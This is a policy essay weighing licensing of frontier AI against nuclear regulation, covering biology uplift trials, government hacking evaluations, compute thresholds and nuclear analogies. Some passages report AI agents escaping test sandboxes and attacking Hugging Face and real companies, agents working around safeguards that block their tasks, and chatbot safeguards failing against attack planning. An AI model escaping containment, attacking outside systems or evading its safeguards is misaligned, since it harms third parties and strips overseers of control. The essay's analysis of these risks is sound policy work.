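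AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI hinders beginners, while the high end would mean that about 13 in 100 complete a task that 5 in 100 complete without it.

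The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial effect, but it counts against confident predictions of one, since experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

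Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist would recognize bad advice that a beginner would follow. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, didn't have to buy materials or combine the steps into one project. In December 2025, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Hong and colleagues' trial supports a weaker claim, that AI users got further through the work but did not finish it more often.

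### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence on hacking is stronger and more recent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on hacking exercises at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By May, the model had also finished "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial controls, according to Help Net Security's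 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). On 1 December AISI published results for its hardest network yet, "Zero Energy", which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes.

| Results reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
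| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without instructions on how to do it. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Even the higher cost is much less than a skilled human attacker would charge for several weeks of work.

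Several features made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' stronger protections. Nobody was watching the network to respond to an intruder. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra succeeded at about half of the evasion tasks, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

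However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He cited AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and expected open models with hacking abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

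In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity", the most serious rating under its own safety rules (quoted in Goryachev, 2026). According to Mathrubhumi (2026), the rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access and strengthened its internal containment before releasing the model. A company's rating of its own product is weaker evidence than a government test, because calling a model too dangerous can also promote it, but AISI's December results broadly agree with OpenAI's rating.

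The pace at which models' hacking ability improves matters for licensing, as well as its current level. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. By May two models had exceeded that trend, but AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

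These results are better evidence that models can carry out attacks than that the attacks would cause large-scale harm. A wealthy developer could pay for the harm done by a thief who takes over one company's network, if a court held the developer responsible. The harm would exceed what the developer could pay if attackers used many copies of a model to disable hospitals or power grids at the same time. Nobody has demonstrated this, though the low cost per attack makes it easier to imagine.

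### Attack plans from ordinary chatbots

The GAO tests that Senator Hassan relies on used models that were open to anyone in spring 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to help plan a bombing and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators checked the plans through experts and site visits and judged them largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The plans had faults, including inaccurate maps and a date on which the target event wasn't taking place.

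The GAO acknowledged that the details "were not novel" and that many were available online, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The agency argued that AI had done in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months, but this is its own judgement, because the investigators had no comparison group working without AI. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO considered measuring any speed advantage to be outside the scope of its work. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

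The tests are good evidence that safeguards fail against a patient user, but they do little to show that AI has made mass killing easier. The bombers who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 planned the attack without AI. The companies say their newer models are safer, and Hassan replies that the older ones remain available. She told NHPR that she does not want companies "learning in public at the nation's expense".

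### Harm so far

No AI incident on the public record has caused mass casualties. The known harms are mostly thefts, frauds and break-ins. Criminals have used ARTEX since at least August 2026, and in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure of more than 2,250 organizations given for another campaign counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches, although some accounts of the FBI's warning suggest that the organizations were breached.

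In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Both companies disclosed the attack, which The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes as autonomous.

Nobody is known to have been hurt, but the incident matters to the case for licensing because the operator lost control of its own experiment. A uranium plant has to report an accidental chain reaction even if no one is hurt, since the next one may be worse. The attack also happened during testing, so a law that required permission only for public release would not have covered it.

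People have blamed AI for some events it probably didn't cause. On 12 and 13 November, a Microsoft outage and a failure in American air traffic control disrupted offices and cancelled more than 12,000 flights. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect and that aviation officials found no evidence that AI was involved in the air traffic control failure.

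### Whether to wait for a disaster

The case for waiting starts from the fact that hundreds of millions of people use AI models and the feared catastrophe has not happened. The best trial in biology found that AI helped less than experts had predicted, and the most impressive hacking results came from networks without human defenders. Many of the gravest forecasts are also not based on any measurement. Common Dreams cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that "things go really, really badly", but this is one executive's opinion, not an experimental result. The United States began to license nuclear material in the 1950s, after nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities, and AI has caused no comparable harm. A government could require licences for almost any new technology if an imagined catastrophe were enough to justify them.

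Supporters of licensing answer that its purpose is to prevent the first disaster, so it makes no sense to require one as proof. The years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in ten each year, four years would pass without one about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2023 could not, so the safety record of the weaker models is poor evidence of how safe the stronger ones are.

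Waiting until after a disaster to build a competent regulator is risky because governments would probably take years to do it. Bringing integrated safety analysis to American nuclear fuel plants took thirteen years. If open-weight models stay four to six months behind the frontier, a dangerous ability could be on thousands of private computers long before a new regulator was ready.

This reasoning would not justify licensing everything if it required evidence of danger, even without a disaster. For hacking, that evidence now exists. Government testers have watched models break into networks that earlier models could not, though it is still a forecast that such abilities could cause a national emergency. The damage from a pandemic would plainly exceed any company's ability to pay, but nobody has shown that AI makes one much more likely. The first condition, that the harm is large enough to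 require permission in advance, is therefore reasonably well supported for models with the strongest hacking abilities and more speculative for the others.

A legislature can repeal a licensing law that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once they are released. This favours acting early, though less strongly because the agency and the companies that have already paid to comply may both resist repeal.

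## Whether an AI model resembles a hazardous material

Lawmakers can regulate uranium by naming the material and setting limits in grams. If an AI model were enough like enriched uranium, the second condition for licensing, that lawmakers can define the dangerous thing, would be easy to meet. According to Daalder in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Dario Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon stop resembling aeroplanes or cars, which inspection and engineering standards can keep reasonably safe, and start to resemble nuclear material that could be used in weapons.

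Governments license airliners to prevent crashes, and bomb-grade uranium mainly to keep the wrong people from getting it. Arguments about AI often mix the two concerns.

### Weapons and power plants

The weapons comparison is about access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody diverts material to military use, according to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023). Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, adds that the inspections give confidence that nobody can use the sites themselves to develop weapons. The inspections do not check whether a reactor might overheat.

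The comparison with nuclear power plants is about accidents, in which a law-abiding company loses control of its own equipment. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

American nuclear fuel plants are subject to security categories that address theft and an integrated safety analysis that addresses accidents. An AI law could adopt either without the other.

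### Matching the parts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and training to enrichment. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. The comparison can be extended to AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser. An agent is in some ways like the power station that uses the fuel.

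Five properties matter most for controlling the physical parts:

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Only an enrichment plant can make it | Very few companies make the best ones | Expensive to train, but plentiful once released |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy it | Copying takes a chip factory | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Detectability | Radioactive, and easy to weigh and sample | Not radioactive, but large clusters use a lot of power | Looks like any other large file |
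| Source of the danger | The material, especially when highly enriched | The models they train and run | The model's abilities, instructions and tools together |
| Harmless uses | Few, mainly reactor fuel | Many kinds of computing | Most kinds of office and scientific work |

### Chips as centrifuges

Chips and centrifuges are the closest match of the four. Both are specialized machines that are hard to make and are used in large numbers. Chips may be easier to control. Sastry and colleagues note that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

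Chips give off no radiation, so a smuggled crate of them would be harder for border guards to detect than a crate of uranium. A training cluster is much more conspicuous because it uses so much power. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 20,000 of the leading chips of 2024 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and forty of the same chips would draw about 50 kilowatts, roughly as much as a rapid car charger. Controlling chips is therefore much more effective at stopping someone from training a frontier model than from running one.

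In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn deny that chips can serve as AI's equivalent of enriched uranium. They argue that export controls work only if the countries imposing them have something no one else can get. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips in time. More efficient algorithms could also reduce the need for the best hardware.

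Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They expect progress in hardware and software to erode controls on compute, and suggest that such controls may delay the spread of a dangerous ability rather than prevent it. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, is more confident that governments can control access to the chips. The main disagreement is over how long the delay would last and whether governments would use it well. Smuggling is a bigger problem for an export ban than for a domestic licence, since the American companies that would need a licence build their data centres in the open.

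### Training compute as enrichment work

Nuclear engineers can calculate how much work it takes to enrich uranium. They first assign a value to each kilogram, which depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Engineers calculate separative work by multiplying the weight of the product, the waste and the original feed each by its value per kilogram. They add the totals for the product and the waste, subtract the total for the feed, and express the result in separative work units.

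If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, producing a kilogram of uranium at 4 per cent takes about 5.3 units of enrichment work, and producing a kilogram at 90 per cent takes about 193. The kilogram at 90 per cent would require about 24 kilograms of the 4 per cent uranium, which took about 128 units to produce. A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material.

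Training compute is also a running total of work, which an inspector can estimate from the number of chips a company used, their speed and how long they ran. General-purpose models provide a head start toward dangerous ones too. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on dangerous data.

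Compute predicts an AI model's abilities less reliably than separative work predicts uranium enrichment. The enrichment formula is exact, and producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes as much separative work today as it did in 1945. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Extra compute also improves a model's predictions of text fairly smoothly, but Sastry and colleagues warn that this doesn't reliably predict its performance on a particular task, which can improve suddenly. A uranium inspector who doubts the calculation can measure a sample from the cylinder, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure how dangerous a model's weights are.

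### Weights as enriched material

Like enriched uranium, a model's weights concentrate a large investment in something small enough to steal. Sastry and colleagues consider the release of weights a significant limit of their own comparison. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is usually not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. But someone with moderate expertise who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step.

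The accounting rules for uranium depend on theft causing a measurable shortfall. An operator that should have 100 kilograms and finds 98 knows that something is wrong. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer would not discover the theft by counting its files. It would have to rely on network records or other traces of the transfer. The copy works as well as the original, and the thief can make more.

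In this respect, weights are more like a pathogen, which a laboratory can grow from a few cells. Klyman and Piliero suggest that developers of AI that could cause a massive cyberattack should meet standards similar to those for research that makes lethal pathogens more dangerous. The resemblance is limited because weights on a disc do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas a person can catch Ebola from a broken vial.

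Uranium is to some extent dangerous in itself, because too much of it in the wrong arrangement can start an accidental chain reaction. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, which criticizes the comparison with weapons, observes that the harm from a released model mostly comes later, through what people do with it. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design medicines and could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They contrast this with nuclear technology, where they see a sharp distinction between peaceful and military use.

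The contrast between nuclear material and AI models can be exaggerated, because material usable in weapons also has civilian uses. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and France recycles plutonium into fuel for its power stations. Still, a regulator can tell a good deal about the likely use of uranium from its enrichment, and much less about the likely use of a model from its weights.

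The range of harmless uses also affects how much a country would lose by mistakenly refusing a licence. A country that refused a licence for a new enrichment plant could usually buy its reactor fuel elsewhere. If it blocked a safe frontier model, it could lose benefits in medicine, software and most other work done on a computer.

### Running agents as operating plants

An AI agent has an operator, limits on what it may do, and a way to switch it off. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that has much the same purpose as the containment building around a reactor. Daalder recounts that Anthropic's models got out of a test environment three times and attacked the systems of real companies. Anthropic discovered this by checking its logs after OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face, whereas a nuclear fuel plant has alarms for an accidental chain reaction.

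An AI agent differs from a reactor in that it may try to get around its safeguards. A reactor pump may break, but it won't try several ways of getting past a valve. Some agents do something close to that when a safeguard blocks their assigned task, and human attackers certainly do.

This affects safety calculations. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000. If they fail independently, only one request in 100,000 gets past both. But if half of the requests that fool the monitor also fool the filter, one in 2,000 gets past both, and an attacker will keep looking for requests of that kind. A common cause can also defeat several safeguards at a nuclear plant, but seldom because someone is searching for a weak point.

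A power station stays in one place, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in several countries within minutes. The comparison with a power station therefore suits agents best when they run in a known company's data centre under continuous supervision.

### Which objections apply to which comparison

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is useful in almost every part of the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They add that even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position, while the military value of AI rises gradually with performance. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage like that of nuclear weapons, but they consider superintelligence an unproven concept.

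Klyman and Piliero add that AI is mostly in private hands. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in that magazine, reports the further complaint that the comparison credits nuclear arms control with disputed successes. North Korea, for example, built its bomb despite the controls.

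These are good reasons to doubt that an international agency could stop advanced AI from spreading, as the IAEA tries to do with nuclear weapons. They are much weaker objections to the comparison with nuclear plants. A government can require backup cooling for a reactor whether or not other countries know how to build reactors. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations, and the stations must be safe whether their electricity goes to a hospital or an arms factory.

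The critics do not rule out licensing either. Horowitz and Kahn's preferred regulatory models include the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to let a company sell a drug. Klyman and Piliero think governments can limit who builds the most advanced AI models because the chips are scarce. They also think it is close to impossible to stop an openly released model from spreading, and this supports requiring permission before release.

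The plant comparison also has weaknesses. Developers can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Each new model also replaces one whose failures they had begun to understand, so they don't build up the long record that plant engineers rely on.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, takes the comparison between AI and nuclear plants seriously but objects to how prominent people in AI use it. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for *Time*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that their talk of extinction depends on the unproven risk that today's language models will soon lead to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. Nuclear safety engineers, by contrast, examine every component and take small failures seriously, because a disaster usually begins with one. On this view, people misuse nuclear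 regulation when they invoke it only for hypothetical future systems.

Her argument is awkward for a company that asks for nuclear-style rules on future models while selling its current ones with ordinary software testing. A nuclear fuel plant must report some equipment failures even if they endangered nobody. By the same standard, a licensed AI developer would have to report faulty filters, wrongly set permissions and flaws in purchased software, as well as signs that a model might try to escape control.

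The objection is weaker against proposals based on abilities that models already have. Khlaaf wrote in October 2023, more than two years before government testers saw models autonomously take over simulated company networks. Her method also need not require nuclear-grade scrutiny of every chatbot, because an AI law, like the nuclear rules, could demand little of most developers while holding the few that need a licence accountable for small faults.

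### Whether an analogy needs a close match

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not much alike. She searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI, and reviewed 43 of them. They fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is fairly new and includes the studies of nuclear plant safety. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic", while most studies that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the limits of using the agency as a model.

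She identifies three uses of the comparison that do not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between countries. It offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one study, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered similar ones. Even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

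Hatz's sample probably favours the analogy. She left out works that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or recommending anything for AI, so most of the authors she read had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying. Her finding also gives limited support to licensing. She separates looser uses of the analogy from the direct transfer of a nuclear policy, which requires close similarity. A statute that licensed model weights as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses uranium would be a direct transfer, and it would have to account for the copying of weights. Much less similarity would be needed if a statute borrowed only the operator's duty to show that it has the danger under control.

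### Three difficult cases

Suppose a criminal group steals a copy of a frontier model's weights. The weapons comparison fits the danger before the theft, when the developer should be guarding the file as a Category I site guards its uranium, but it is little help afterwards. The thieves' copy runs without the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as filters on requests and the power to close an account, so they are in effect operating a plant without its safety systems. A licence could make security against theft a condition of training the model, but it would not bind the thieves.

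The second case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. Nothing quite like this happens with uranium, since a cylinder of enriched uranium can't enrich the natural uranium stored beside it. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the large model's output takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about one part in 20,000 of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The small model would normally acquire only some of the large one's abilities, but these might include a dangerous ability.

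Distillation trains a small model on a large model's answers, which a paying customer can collect without stealing anything. Rules on the custody of weights would therefore not cover it, and a rule based on the compute used to train the small model might not either. A licensing authority could require the large model's developer to watch for customers who collect enough answers to train another model, or it could test the small model's capabilities.

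In the third case, a company connects a model that is harmless as a chatbot to equipment that can do damage, such as the switches of an electrical grid or a machine that makes DNA. The weights haven't changed, so a rule about dangerous weights would not apply. Nuclear safety rules cover something similar. Two containers of enriched uranium that are safe apart may start a chain reaction if a worker puts them side by side, so the operator has to control the arrangement of the uranium as well as the amount.

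The plant comparison handles this case better because it puts the duty on whoever runs the whole system. But that would often be a power company or laboratory that bought access to the model, rather than the developer. A system also need not depend on one particular model. The hacking tool ARTEX, for example, runs on many companies' models. Licensing every dangerous combination of model and equipment could involve thousands of applicants, most of which have never trained a model, compared with a handful for a licence to train frontier models.

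## Drawing the line by computing power or company size

A licence to train frontier models would affect only a handful of companies, but the law would have to identify them before they trained anything. Most lawmakers who have tried this have used training compute, and several have added a test of the company's revenue or spending.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, unlike its test results. EU lawmakers relied on this when they wrote the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Recital 112*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute beforehand.

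Compute is also expensive. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a rather low rental price. A threshold at either level would exempt most universities and small start-ups. The company that rents out the chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model, at least with the methods it has at the time.

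### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token can be written as:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and D is the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

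Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's line of 10²⁵ but well under half of California's 10²⁶.

An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Llama's training would therefore take 20,000 of these chips about ten weeks, and longer in practice, because chips seldom run near their rated speed. An inspector would have reason to question a developer that claimed to have trained the same model on 1,000 chips in a month.

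The formula is harder to apply to a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's line. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the line. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations DeepSeek actually performed. But *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found that the rules of the time did not specify how to treat such models, and recommended counting all the experts.

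*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists further questions that a law would have to answer. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute its users consume might count as training. These questions can be answered, but two states could answer them differently, and the same model might then need a licence in one but not the other.

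### What crossing each line triggers

No existing compute threshold triggers a licence. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this can mean notifying before training is complete. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

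The line creates only a presumption. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as risky on other grounds, such as its number of users. A much lower line, at 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a short report when it releases the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. If the company and its affiliates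 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. New York's law uses the same two thresholds.

The figure of 10²⁶ came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about models above it. No known model exceeded that threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state bills had adopted the number, including California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly, the bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

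### How the line loses its meaning

Suppose lawmakers choose 10²⁶ FLOP because tests show that models of that size can take over a company's network. As methods improve, the compute needed for that ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

If the computing power needed for an ability falls threefold a year, one that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. If it falls sixfold a year, the same ability takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

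Meanwhile, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued for the same two years, the frontier would move from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A regulator would have to lower the line to 1.1 × 10²⁵ to keep it at the original dangerous ability (at the threefold rate), or raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁷ to keep it at the frontier, a 144-fold difference. Heim and Koessler see reasons for moving in each direction, since lowering the line keeps up with the danger but brings in more and smaller companies. A line that stays at 10²⁶ covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and misses efficient models that have the ability lawmakers were worried about.

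The estimate C = 6ND also leaves out much of what now makes models capable. After the initial training on text, called pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, a checker scores the results, and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, relied heavily on this method. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, work after pre-training used to take about 1 per cent of the training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to rise. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

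California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so a large enough run could still take a developer over it. But total compute is still not a reliable measure of ability, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model much more than one used for pre-training. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI does not publish the totals.

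A model can also improve without more training by doing more computation when someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly 100 times as much compute as it would if it wrote 1,000. None of this counts as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the line might become as powerful this way as those above it, although a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. A threshold could include computation at the time of use, but it would then depend on what each customer did with the model, which the developer can't know when it applies for a licence.

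Distillation gets around the line more directly. In the earlier example, training a small model on 10 billion tokens of a large model's answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The AI Act's preamble suggests also counting the compute used to generate such training data. Generating the answers with Llama 3.1 405B would take 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total would still be less than a thousandth of the EU's line. The small model would come near the line only if the compute used to train the large model were counted too.

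The small model might still be regulated. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU can also classify a model by indicators and benchmarks, whatever its compute. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its law that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Someone who starts from an open-weight model can use even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes under 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

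### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, because it is only loosely related to a model's abilities, which are only loosely related to risk. They defend a compute threshold as a first filter for picking out the small number of models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models then determine which precautions the developer must take.

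Other laws also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level before it does a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there, although a platform with 44 million may be no safer. Tonnage thresholds for chemical plants are similar, but a tonne of chlorine, unlike a given amount of computing power, is as dangerous today as it was in 1996.

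Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and easier to reverse its consequences should be. Crossing a compute line would be a good reason to make a company notify the government and test its model. It might also justify temporary security measures, which the company could relax if the tests found nothing alarming, but it would not be a good reason to refuse a licence. In a licensing system, compute could determine who has to apply, but the authority would need other evidence to decide the application.

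They expected that improvements after pre-training would rarely let a model match one with tens or hundreds of times more pre-training compute, but this prediction has held up less well. They made it before OpenAI released o1, and o1-mini's performance is evidence against it, at least in coding and mathematics. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later work used so little and developers repeat it so often. That recommendation was reasonable when later work used about 1 per cent of total compute, but it is harder to defend when the share is 20 per cent.

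Sara Hooker, who headed the research group Cohere For AI when she wrote her essay, doubts that compute is good enough even as a filter. Her main evidence is that small models have improved rapidly. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, an older model with 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. She also observes that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

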